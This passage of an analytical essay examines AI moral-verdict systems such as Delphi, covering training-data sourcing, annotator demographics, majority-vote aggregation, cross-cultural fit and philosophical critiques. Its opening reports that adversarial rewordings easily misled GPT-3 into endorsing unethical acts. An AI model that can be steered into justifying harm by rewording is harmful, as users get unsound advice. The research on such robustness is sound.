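A model can beat people on average and still be so easy to mislead because the two make different kinds of mistakes. The human raters misread scenarios or clicked the wrong button, and some justified a wrong answer in an obviously incorrect way. Many such mistakes are accidents, and a majority vote can correct most of them. If three raters each make a mistake on 5 percent of items, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-3's errors depended on the wording, so asking it three times in the same words would not help much, and a person who found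 a wording that misled it could use that wording again.

Two further results in the paper suggest that neither using larger models nor asking for explanations is an easy remedy. Albrecht and colleagues saw signs that larger models were easier to fool on some examples. Imbue, in its company summary, makes the stronger claim that in "many cases" larger models, up to the size of GPT-3, were more certain of the wrong answer. When the team prompted models to explain their reasoning, the models often gave alarming justifications of unethical acts.

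The team was looking for failures, so their experiment shows that harmful rewordings were easy to find, but not how often an ordinary user would come across one. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so the results may not hold for newer models. The warning about averages still applies, because a model's score on fixed items doesn't show how it responds when the wording changes.

### Newer models

The same warning applies to a result with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the model's ratings of moral and immoral actions correlated with people's at .95, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation held across ages and genders. Some people took it as a reason to use models in place of human participants, which the paper argues against.

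The actions ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, so a model can get a very high correlation by rating the terrible acts as worse than the petty ones. Rewording could change individual ratings quite a lot without changing that order.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested the effect of wording. They started from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which members of the public decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto had earlier put such dilemmas to several language models, with the two options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported that most of the models, like people, preferred saving humans over pets and many lives over few.

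Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on 50,000 dilemmas and got virtually the same results. Then they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks the same letter has no preference about people or pets, so Oh and Demberg looked for another source of the pattern and found it in the software that had generated the dilemmas. The option that saved more lives was Case 1 in 6,256 dilemmas and Case 2 in only 2,086. A model that always chose Case 1 would save the greater number 75 percent of the time and appear to value saving more lives. It would also appear to favor pets over humans, since the option that saved the pets was Case 1 in about 75 percent of the dilemmas that set pets against humans.

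With the options balanced, Oh and Demberg then gave four open models 16 versions of each dilemma. They reversed the labels, swapped the order of the cases, changed the punctuation between the parts of the prompt, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving. None of these changes altered the dilemma. The table gives the share of answers that changed from the original version, averaged over the variations, and the share of dilemmas on which the answer stayed the same in all 16 versions.

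| Model | Changed, with "Case 1/2" labels | Changed, with "(A)/(B)" labels | Same in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. The smaller models' figures strongly support this, since guessing would produce a change rate of about 50 percent. The conclusion is less secure for the largest model. If its changes had been spread randomly across the dilemmas, only about 3 percent of its answers would have stayed the same across all 16 versions, and the actual figure is four times that. The changes probably clustered on particular dilemmas, perhaps those where the two cases were closely matched. The model was most consistent about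 saving more lives and saving humans over pets, which are also the preferences that most people would defend.

Oh and Demberg also ran the models with some randomness in their answers, so some of the instability would presumably have appeared even if the prompt had stayed the same. They did rule out an inability to follow the instructions, because the models' accuracy was high across the variations when one option killed people and the other harmed nobody. GPT-4 showed fairly consistent preferences in the balanced experiment but was not part of the test with 16 versions.

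People rarely ask for advice in the form of Case 1 and Case 2, but they do ask yes/no questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chat models with samples of people in the United States on such questions. It examined omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting.

To detect a bias towards answering "no", a researcher has to ask the question both ways round. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to report a colleague. A model with omission bias will answer "no" to "Should I report her?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?", consistently favouring inaction. A model that merely leans towards "no" will answer "no" to both.

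Cheung and colleagues found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the phrasing of the question. The same pattern appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The researchers also compared models with and without the extra training that makes a chatbot, and the results suggested that this training was the likely source of the pattern.

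All the models in these tests came out before 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the percentages describe systems that few people still use. Anyone can repeat the check on a current model by asking it for advice twice, once about whether to act and once about whether to hold back.

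## Who labelled the training data and whom the verdicts fit

A system could give the same verdict however a question is worded and still repeat the opinions of a few people in one country. To find out whose opinions Delphi's verdicts reflect, some researchers read the documentation of the Norm Bank's sources to see who wrote the judgments and what they were about. Others asked people in many countries to judge the same situations and compared the answers.

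### Where the situations came from

Social Chemistry makes up about 87 percent of the Norm Bank, so most of what Delphi learned depends on how one team collected that dataset. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) draws its 104,000 situations from four sources. About 32,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 are titles from "Am I the Asshole?". Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 12,000 are titles from the archive of Dear Abby, an American advice column.

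Reddit supplied about 60 percent of the situations. "Am I the Asshole?", the forum that critics mention most, supplied 29 percent, less than their criticism might suggest. Talat and colleagues cite a study that found Reddit's users younger and more often male than the general population. Crowdworkers wrote the judgments, so Reddit mainly affects which situations the data cover. A forum for people who wonder whether they behaved badly has many posts about roommates, weddings and ex-boyfriends, but probably very few about what a tenant farmer owes his landlord.

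Each crowdworker read a situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the examples include "It is unacceptable to injure a person", "People should not steal from others" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". The worker never had to weigh the rules against each other and decide whether this punch was wrong.

Forbes and colleagues also told the workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. This probably made the rules more conventional, because adults tend to tell small children what nearly everyone accepts and keep their doubts to themselves. If so, the rules reflect what Americans teach children more accurately than what they think themselves.

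### The people who wrote the judgments

All five of the Norm Bank's sources relied on crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *NLPositionality* that the Social Chemistry workers were largely white, female, college-educated, in their thirties and from the United States. Forbes and colleagues, who built Social Chemistry, described their subject as the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America and reported that judgments varied somewhat with the worker's characteristics.

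Delphi's builders were less careful at first. Talat and colleagues counted the word "diverse" sixteen times in the 2021 paper and asked what it could mean. The paper offered no evidence that the workers held diverse moral views, and gave no sign that anyone had asked them about their views. The available records suggested that the workers' backgrounds were not diverse. The word best fits the examples, which came from five collections made for different purposes, though all five drew partly on Reddit.

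The builders had written that the judgments came from crowdworkers "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". That only means nobody selected the workers by background, and the job could still have attracted mostly one kind of person.

Jiang and colleagues dropped the claim in the 2025 journal version, where they describe the judgments as coming "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They had no direct access to the people who labelled the source datasets, so they compiled what the original papers reported. They also hired raters to decide whether Delphi's answers were plausible, but did not record the raters' age or gender because comparing groups was outside the study's scope. This is a strange gap in a project they call descriptive, because any description of moral opinion describes the opinions of particular people.

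The public release of Social Chemistry doesn't include the demographics of the workers who labelled it. For the part of the dataset it used, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to get the workers' gender, age and income from the dataset's creators.

None of this shows that the workers agreed with each other. Talat and colleagues call demographic attributes an imperfect proxy for moral views, and two white graduates in Ohio can hold very different ones. But according to the records, some people, such as Sri Lankans, had almost no chance to give their views, and disagreement among Americans doesn't make up for their absence.

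### Judgments that are not about morality

Delphi's verdicts on soy milk and on Mormons drinking coffee suggested that its training had mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Talat and colleagues added two more examples. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant, just as it did for Mormons, so a reader can't tell whether the answer is a health warning or a religious rule. It also called cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible", a political position on which many people disagree.

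These are Delphi's outputs, so they are only indirect evidence of what the Norm Bank contains. Forbes and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They expected workers to write rules that weren't about morality, gave "It is good to eat when you are hungry" as an example, and had workers mark whether each rule concerned morality, a social norm or some other kind of advice.

They also had good reason to collect social norms that are not strictly moral. Such norms help people keep order, be polite and feel they belong, and a machine that ignored them would deal badly with people. The designer of a household robot, for example, would want it to know that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. Delphi's builders went further and denied that any coherent line separates moral norms from conventional ones.

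Even if no sharp line separates morality from advice, the clear cases on either side still differ, so the builders could have kept the workers' rough sorting. The journal version lists the parts of Social Chemistry that they used: the rule, the action, the situation, the class of judgment and its wording. The list omits the label that separates morality from advice and another in which workers estimated how many people would agree with the judgment. The builders had both labels from the beginning, and using them might have answered some of the critics' complaints.

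### What a majority label hides

When several people label an item, researchers usually keep the answer that most of them gave. Suppose that a share *p* of a population would call an act wrong and the rest would call it fine, and that three raters come from this population at random. The majority label is "wrong" if all three say so or if exactly two do, which happens with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

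For *p* = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4 percent. For *p* = 0.55 it gives 57.5 percent. The table compares three raters with a single rater and with a panel of 101.

| Share of the population who say "wrong" | One rater gives "wrong" | Three raters vote "wrong" | 101 raters vote "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57.5% | about 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

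The stored label is the same word in every row, although the population is almost evenly split in the first row and close to consensus in the last. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because it makes the label match the majority view more reliably and so removes the minority view more thoroughly.

It is also generous to assume that workers are drawn at random. Imagine that 80 percent of a platform's workers belong to a group in which four in five think some act is fine, and the other 20 percent to one in which nine in ten think it is wrong. A majority of three randomly chosen workers will vote "fine" about 73 percent of the time. The smaller group's nearly unanimous view will look like ordinary noise in the labels.

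This argument applies to the Norm Bank less directly than its critics thought. Delphi's builders used majority votes of three to grade its answers on 1,000 test items. In the first version of their paper, Talat and colleagues mistakenly described those votes as the source of the Norm Bank's labels. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules, and only some of the rules have extra sets. Most of the rules were therefore labelled by one worker, without a vote.

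A single worker is more likely than a panel to give an unusual answer, but a large collection of single answers preserves more of the disagreement than a collection of majority votes. Suppose the data contain a thousand very similar items on which 70 percent of people would say "wrong". With one worker per item, roughly 700 labels will be "wrong" and 300 "fine", and training will push the model towards giving "wrong" a probability of 70 percent. With the majority label from three workers, that figure would be 78 percent. Delphi may therefore have learned something about how divided people are from the Norm Bank, but that information was lost when it showed only a single answer.

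The votes did affect Delphi's reported success. When people are split 55 to 45, three random raters will disagree about three-quarters of the time, and the outvoted rater's view then doesn't affect whether Delphi's answer counts as plausible. A high score on such items means that Delphi's answers usually matched the view of two raters out of three.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to store the votes. Scruples, one of the Norm Bank's own sources, keeps the number of people who gave each answer, and Lourie and colleagues proposed that models should predict the whole division of opinion. If *q*(*j* | *s*) is the share of people who gave judgment *j* on situation *s*, training can aim to make

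Σ *q*(*j* | *s*) log *p*(*j* | *s*), summed over the possible judgments,

as large as possible. This reaches its maximum when the model's probabilities equal the shares, so a 70–30 split teaches the model 70 and 30. With a majority label, *q* is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else, and the model learns to be certain. Delphi's builders used only Scruples' pairs of actions, and trained Delphi to pick the more acceptable one.

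Storing the share of annotators who chose each label still doesn't show who disagreed with whom. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. The predictions share most of the network, with a small separate output for each annotator. A user can still compute a majority from the predictions, but can also see how much they vary and treat wide variation as a sign that the question is contested.

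*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) has the user decide whose judgments count by specifying a jury, for example six men and six women. The model predicts how individual annotators with those characteristics would label the item, then combines the predictions. Every dataset has a jury in this sense, usually whoever signed up for the work. The method makes the choice of jury visible but doesn't settle who should be on it. It also can't include people who never labelled anything, and it needs information about the annotators, which the public release of Social Chemistry leaves out.

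Santy and colleagues recommend that researchers publish individual annotations and stop forcing a single answer onto items that divide people. Social Chemistry makes this possible for 400 rules, 100 from each of its four sources. Fifty workers labelled each of these rules. If 70 percent of people would choose a given label, a random sample of 50 will usually put the share between 57 and 83 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish a consensus from an even split. But the sample might include only six or seven raters from a smaller group, which is too few to say much about that group.

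### Volunteers in many countries

Records of who labelled a dataset can suggest, but not show, that its verdicts fit some people better than others. Santy and colleagues tested whether they do. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Delphi, so they were auditing their own system.

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. They advertised the study with the question, "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" Each volunteer rated 25 situations from "very bad" to "very good" and, after each rating, saw how the AI and other people from the same country had answered. In all, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings of 300 situations from Social Chemistry. The researchers chose situations on which Social Chemistry's workers had expected only about half the public to agree. Together with a parallel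 study of hate speech, the project reached 87 countries.

The researchers averaged each volunteer group's ratings of each situation. They then compared these averages separately with Social Chemistry's original ratings, Delphi's scores and the answers of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together and is 0 when they have no linear relation. The country groups in the table come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's values.

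| Where the volunteers had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
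| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Social Chemistry also matched native speakers of English (0.76) better than non-native speakers (0.62), and people with a college education (0.74) better than those who had not reached high school (0.56). Only volunteers in the United States were asked about their ethnicity, and among them the figure was 0.73 for white people, 0.62 for Latinos and 0.61 for Black people. Non-binary people agreed with the dataset and both models less than men and women did.

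Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The country figures don't quite support the word "Western". Social Chemistry fits volunteers from Confucian countries about as well as those from English-speaking ones, and clearly better than those from Protestant or Catholic Europe. The conclusion is weaker still for Delphi, which fits six of the nine country groups moderately and about equally, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.61, and does worse for Latin America and for African and Islamic countries.

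### How far to trust the correlations

The groups gave different numbers of ratings, which alone would make their correlations differ. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per situation, while those from African and Islamic countries gave about one. A single rating depends much more on who happened to answer than an average of 28 does, and this randomness lowers a correlation even when the group as a whole agrees with the dataset.

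A standard formula in psychological testing gives an idea of the size of the effect. If *ρ* is the correlation between two individual raters from the same group, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

and the correlation one observes is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Take *ρ* = 0.5, which is close to the agreement that Santy and colleagues measured among English-speaking volunteers. The reliability is 0.97 for 28 raters and 0.5 for one. If two groups agreed equally well with Social Chemistry, and the first had 28 ratings per situation and a correlation of 0.76, the second, with one rating per situation, would show about 0.55. The figure for African and Islamic countries is 0.54.

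This comparison therefore can't show whether people in Cairo or Lagos share the moral opinions of Mechanical Turk workers. The volunteers from these countries also agreed unusually little with one another, perhaps because the category covers so many different societies.

Random noise from having few ratings doesn't explain all of the differences. Latin America has twice as many ratings as the Baltic countries but a far lower correlation. The gap between native English speakers and everyone else is the most convincing, because the non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per situation. With that many, noise should have lowered their correlation only to a little over 0.7, but it was 0.62.

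The researchers also suggest that datasets tend to align with the people who labelled them. Their figures for age don't fit this very well. Social Chemistry's workers were mostly in their thirties, but the dataset correlates less with volunteers aged 30 to 40 (0.66) than with those in their twenties (0.74) or fifties (0.69).

GPT-4's figures are similar to Social Chemistry's in most rows, although OpenAI built it quite separately from the Norm Bank. One explanation is that both reflect a much larger body of English-language opinion, of which the Mechanical Turk workers were only a small part. Another is that the volunteers' ratings were noisier in some groups than in others, which would affect every column in the same way. (Newer models have since had to answer whole cross-national surveys, with national samples for comparison.)

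A correlation can also hide disagreement. If a group judged every act one point more harshly than Americans do, its correlation with American ratings wouldn't change. Men's and women's ratings correlate almost equally with Social Chemistry, at 0.73 and 0.74. Yet women rated "Telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, which the researchers count as "bad", while men rated it −0.38, which counts as "okay". Christians rated going to church to practise one's religion 1.33 on average, and people with no religion rated it 0.05. Delphi has to give both groups the same answer in each case.

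The choice of situations and volunteers affects the results in opposite directions. Contested situations make the dataset look worse than it would on acts that hardly anyone disputes, such as helping a friend. The volunteers had internet access, could read English and chose to spend their free time comparing their morals with a machine's, so a volunteer in Hanoi probably has more in common with an American crowdworker than most of her neighbours do. Santy and colleagues accept that their sample doesn't represent the world's population, and the real gaps between countries may well be wider than the ones they found.

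### Cheek-kissing and the left hand

Delphi's own builders, Jiang and colleagues, tested it on the customs of other cultures. Delphi rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which matches the guide to greeting customs that they cite. But it also rated eating with your left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. The builders concluded that Delphi has some cultural awareness, but that this awareness doesn't extend systematically to the whole world.

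Where Delphi had no specific information about a country, it seems to have fallen back on the American answer, and it gave that answer in the same confident tone as the one about France. A few hand-picked examples can't show how often it gets such things right.

The probes were also easier than ordinary questions because each one named the country. A person in Colombo who asks about eating with the left hand has no reason to add "in Sri Lanka". She would presumably receive the judgment of people in the United States, and the answer "it's normal" would not show whose judgment it was.

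The builders' test of human rights gives a little more evidence about whom Delphi serves badly. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3 percent of the rights overall, but about 6 percent for people described by wealth or class, with poor and homeless people among the worst affected. The rate was about 3 percent for people described by the part of the world they came from, such as the Middle East or Africa. Rephrasing the statements to say that people *should have* a right reduced the overall rate to 0.2 percent. Some of the failures may therefore have been accurate descriptions of the world, since in practice many homeless people don't enjoy the right to own property.

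### Norms that most people share

The builders accept that Delphi mainly reflects part of the population of the United States in the twenty-first century, but not that this makes the whole project parochial. They cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. This research includes a comparison of how criminal law treats homicide, and studies of cooperation in 60 societies, of how fairness develops in children in seven societies, and of moral decisions by 70,000 people in 42 countries. They also cite experiments in which ordinary people's philosophical intuitions were surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

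Who gives moral judgments matters much less if those judgments are largely the same everywhere. This is plausible for killing, stealing and betraying a friend, and an American crowdworker's verdicts on those would probably fit most of the world. But the title of the 42-country study begins "Universals and variations", and societies that agree on principles can still disagree about cases. For example, two societies can both condemn disrespect towards parents but disagree about whether moving out at eighteen is disrespectful.

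The reply also fits badly with the builders' refusal to separate moral norms from conventions. The evidence for shared norms is strongest for serious harms and weakest for conventions, so agreement about homicide can't establish that a collection with so much ordinary etiquette is universal. When Forbes and colleagues made Social Chemistry, they expected people in many cultures to judge "punching someone" similarly but to disagree about "kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting".

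So the charge of parochialism is serious for much of what Delphi was built to judge, but fairly weak for the gravest acts. Jiang and colleagues want future systems to learn from a broader, ideally worldwide, population. That would help with queries that name a country, but a wider pool can't by itself fix a system that gives everyone the same answer. Suppose one rater in five came from India or Sri Lanka, and all of them, but nobody else, objected to eating with the left hand. A majority vote of three raters would still return "it's normal" about nine times in ten.

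## The argument that a majority view is not an ethical standard

Suppose the builders of a verdict system recruited raters from every country in proportion to its population, and the system then predicted their majority view without a single mistake. Nobody could call it parochial. Talat and colleagues would still object, because their main argument is about what a majority view is worth as a guide to right and wrong, however well somebody measures it. They call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". In its 2022 version, the argument runs roughly as follows:

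1. A model fitted to recorded judgments can at best reproduce the judgments of the population that supplied them, at the time it supplied them.
2. A moral judgment ranks some actions or states of the world above others, so issuing one on a new case amounts to prescribing how the world ought to be.
3. A verdict system issues such judgments, which makes it normative, whatever its builders call it.
4. It takes its prescriptions from the typical answer in its data, and so treats the average view as the correct one.
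5. The average view tends to favour the status quo and is sometimes badly wrong.
6. Societies correct their moral mistakes through debate and dissent, and a system that prints verdicts leaves no room for either.

Delphi's builders accept that its data limits what it can learn. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a "neural snapshot" of its training data and warned against letting old data shape the future. Delphi arguably didn't even match the views of the crowdworkers behind that data, since it approved of genocide for the sake of jobs and a poll of them would probably not have. The argument's other steps are more open to dispute.

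### Predicting a judgment and making one

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, respond to the charge that it prescribes morality by comparing it to the World Values Survey. Since 1981, the survey has asked thousands of people about their moral views and reported the most common answers by country or region. The social scientists who run it don't endorse those answers, and Jiang and colleagues think readers can take Delphi's outputs in the same way. Going from "most people think this is wrong" to "this is wrong" would take a further argument, which they say they don't offer.

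A survey can report a majority view without endorsing it because its table gives the country, the year, the question and the percentage. Delphi gave none of these details and just printed "it's wrong", so people could reasonably take its answer as an endorsement.

I think Talat and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they equate being normative with "creating and reinforcing norms".

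Publishing an accurate survey might also reinforce a norm, but that doesn't make the World Values Survey a moral code. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite research on this effect by Cristina Bicchieri, who studies social norms. People are more likely to say that others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it.

Talat and colleagues also hold that providing a moral judgment is normative "regardless of context", which is hard to believe. A historian might train a model on American newspapers of the 1850s and ask it about helping a runaway slave. If it printed "it's wrong", she would learn something about the newspapers, and nobody would think she was recommending the return of slaves to their owners, because the setting makes clear how to take the answer. Ask Delphi's setting suggested that its answers were moral advice, since the institute had named the system after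 an oracle and visitors were asking what they should do.

The objection therefore applies mainly to how people present and use a model. Most of it would no longer apply if Delphi labelled its verdicts as predictions about crowdworkers, but it would apply again as soon as someone connected the model to another program. Delphi's builders used it to steer a story-writing program towards morally better sentences, so its verdicts served as a standard for the program's output rather than as statistics about Americans.

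Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, didn't keep strictly to description either. Talat and colleagues point to the builders' talk of a "moral textbook" for machines, and remark that descriptive models don't need textbooks. The human rights test was sensible, but it is better evidence because its standard came from the United Nations and not from the crowdworkers. When Delphi failed to affirm that homeless people have a given right, the builders counted an error without asking whether the crowdworkers would have affirmed it. In a purely descriptive project, a population's refusal to grant a right is a finding, and a model that predicts the refusal is accurate. Jiang and colleagues admit that they used prescriptive standards for evaluation, and note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by prohibiting slavery, excludes the opinions of people who support it.

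### The ox and the jar of marbles

Averaging many opinions can work very well when they are estimates of something measurable. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, reported by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close to the true weight, which could be checked on a scale. Talat and colleagues think treating morality like the ox's weight is a category error.

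Jiang and colleagues use almost the same example to support the opposing view. They take no position on whether objective moral truths exist. They argue that if such truths exist, pooling many people's judgments might approach them, just as averaging many guesses gets close to the number of marbles in a jar. If no such truths exist, the pooled judgments are still a first approximation to the material from which people construct a morality.

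The marbles don't help much even if moral truths exist. Suppose all the guessers share an error *b*, and each also makes an independent error of their own with variance *σ*². The average of *n* guesses then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Adding guessers shrinks the random error in their average towards zero but leaves any shared bias unchanged. If a jar has a hidden false bottom, the average guess of how much it holds will be too high even with a million people guessing.

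A majority's yes/no verdict can go wrong even more badly than a crowd's estimate of a quantity, such as the weight of an ox. If each of 101 people independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Weighing the ox shows whether the crowd was reliable, but nobody has a comparable check for moral questions. Prejudice is also the kind of error that many people share.

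### Prejudice and moral change

Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against the Roma, which is common in much of Europe and is the majority view in some areas. They consider discrimination against Roma unethical, but a model trained on local judgments could learn to approve of it. If someone in such an area asked about refusing to rent a flat to a Roma family, a model that predicted local opinion perfectly might well answer "it's okay".

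They also point out that institutions justified slavery in the nineteenth century and that homophobia was widely acceptable in the twentieth. They quote John Stuart Mill on how a belief that everybody holds in one age can look so absurd in a later one that people struggle to imagine how it ever seemed credible. Later generations will probably view some of today's judgments the same way, and a model trained on today's judgments will repeat them.

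A majority can be wrong even when everyone's opinion is counted. The Roma are a minority in every European country, so a poll that included all of them could still come out against them. Slavery is a less clear example. More than half the people in South Carolina in 1860 were enslaved, and a poll that included them might well have condemned slavery, so much of the fault lay in whose opinion counted.

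Talat and colleagues deny that anyone can check a moral claim the way one checks a weight, so a critic could ask how they know that these majorities are wrong. They don't offer a test, but their argument only requires that majorities are sometimes wrong, and nearly everyone believes that some past majority was. A strict relativist, who thinks "right" means whatever a society approves of, could reject this, but would then have to say that people who campaigned against a popular injustice were wrong until their society came to agree with them.

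### Whether a verdict ends the debate

Talat and colleagues cite the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ+ people as evidence that societies need disagreement to form their moral views. They think people must be able to contest a moral claim and see which norms lie behind it, and that a model that computes verdicts allows neither. They call deriving norms from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part.

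Delphi's website had a button for disagreeing, and people argued about its verdicts in several newspapers, so the charge that it closed off debate doesn't match what happened if taken literally. A verdict ends a debate only if people defer to it or an institution makes it final, as when a landlord's software rejects a tenant who can't appeal. Like the charge of prescribing, this is mostly an objection to certain uses of such a system.

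A better argument is that a model that follows the majority can change its verdict only after most people have changed their minds and someone has collected new labels. In the early years of abolitionism, such a model would have kept classifying the abolitionists' view as wrong. If many people consulted it, it might slow moral change, although Talat and colleagues have no evidence that Delphi did.

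A model could also predict how people disagree. Researchers already had methods for preserving disagreements among annotators, and Jiang and colleagues listed predicting a spread of moral opinions as future work. When they retrained Delphi on visitors' queries, they kept raters' conflicting answers. A system that printed "97 percent say it's wrong, 3 percent say it's fine" would no longer present the average view as correct.

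But the number doesn't show whether the 3 percent are reformers or cranks. A minority that changes people's minds usually does so with arguments, and Delphi answered in phrases too short to include any. Current chatbots can set out a minority's case at length, so this part of the objection is weaker against them.

### Voting on whom a car should spare

Following the majority is easier to defend in politics, where people often have to settle on one rule without agreeing about ethics. The Moral Machine experiment raised the possibility of choosing rules for self-driving cars this way. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) reports that the experiment collected 39.61 million answers from 1.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

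Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to turn such answers into decisions. They described each option by features such as the number and ages of the people it would save. From each voter's answers, they estimated how much weight that voter gave each feature, then averaged the weights across voters. In a new dilemma, the system picks the option that scores highest under the averaged weights, as an estimate of what the public would have chosen.

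Rigley summarises a critique of this approach by Hubert Etienne. The Moral Machine's respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy, and nobody could check whether their answers showed what they thought most ethical. They gave their first reactions, and in Etienne's words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". The experiment also let them choose by age, gender and social status, which he considers morally irrelevant. He adds that people reason about and debate such dilemmas rather than settling them by voting, and that they have a right to their own opinion.

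That last point seems too strong, since democracies regularly vote on serious moral questions, including speed limits that affect how many people die. A vote can make a rule legitimate even if it doesn't make it right, because the people who must live under the rule could take part in the vote, campaign against the rule and later repeal it. This is probably the best argument for a voting-based car, but it applies only to a real vote, and the Moral Machine's volunteers were answering an online quiz. It supports Delphi even less, because the crowdworkers who wrote rules for Social Chemistry had no reason to think they were voting.

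Etienne also opposes letting autonomous vehicles make any ethical decisions, arguing in part that they would save different people rather than more people. Rigley finds this part of the critique less compelling. If the cars caused fewer deaths overall, it's hard to see why a change in who died should cancel the benefit.

### Rawls's competent judges

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, look to John Rawls for philosophical support. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests. Jiang and colleagues note that he never carried out his plan to draw principles from many people's judgments on cases, and that cognitive scientists began trying it in small laboratory studies about fifty years later. They see Delphi as a much larger attempt.

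However, Rawls wanted only judgments that met his conditions for a "considered" judgment, made by people who met his conditions for a "competent judge". The table compares the main conditions with how the Norm Bank's data was produced.

| Rawls's condition | The Norm Bank's crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world | Nearly all of them would presumably qualify |
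| Knowledge of the particular facts of the case | They usually had a sentence or two |
| Readiness to weigh reasons on both sides and allow for one's own biases | Nobody checked |
| Sympathetic understanding of the interests in conflict | Nobody checked |
| Nothing to gain or lose from the judgment | Largely true, though pay per item rewards speed |
| A fair hearing for everyone concerned | A Reddit title gives one side at most |
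| Agreement with competent judges at other times and places | Unknown for most rules, which one worker labelled once |
| A response to the case itself, without consciously applying a principle | Social Chemistry asked workers to write general rules |

Most of the failures come from the task the crowdworkers had to do, not from the workers themselves. Rawls asked for no more than normal intelligence, and asking the public about cases has some merit, because a philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years may judge each case to suit that theory.

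The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that Social Chemistry's builders departed from Rawls's procedure at its first step. Rawls wanted people to respond to cases so that a theorist could look for the principles behind their responses, but Social Chemistry's workers wrote down general rules straight away.

In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues mention that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in such studies. They reply that the studies have shown bottom-up methods to be reliable for describing patterns of moral judgment. This reply is fair if description is the only aim, but Rawls imposed his conditions because he wanted to justify principles.

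O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* offers the builders some support. O'Neil defends Rawls against R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who had accused him of subjectivism, by arguing that any moral argument has to appeal to a consensus at some point. But O'Neil means a consensus among competent judges. A 55 to 45 split among people who signed up for paid tasks is not a consensus, and those people are not clearly a sample of competent judges by Rawls's conditions.

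### Working from both ends

By 1971, Rawls had arrived at a method called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant arguments and theories, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Another reference article, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that a person starts by discarding judgments that change over time, that she has little confidence in, or that she formed while distraught.

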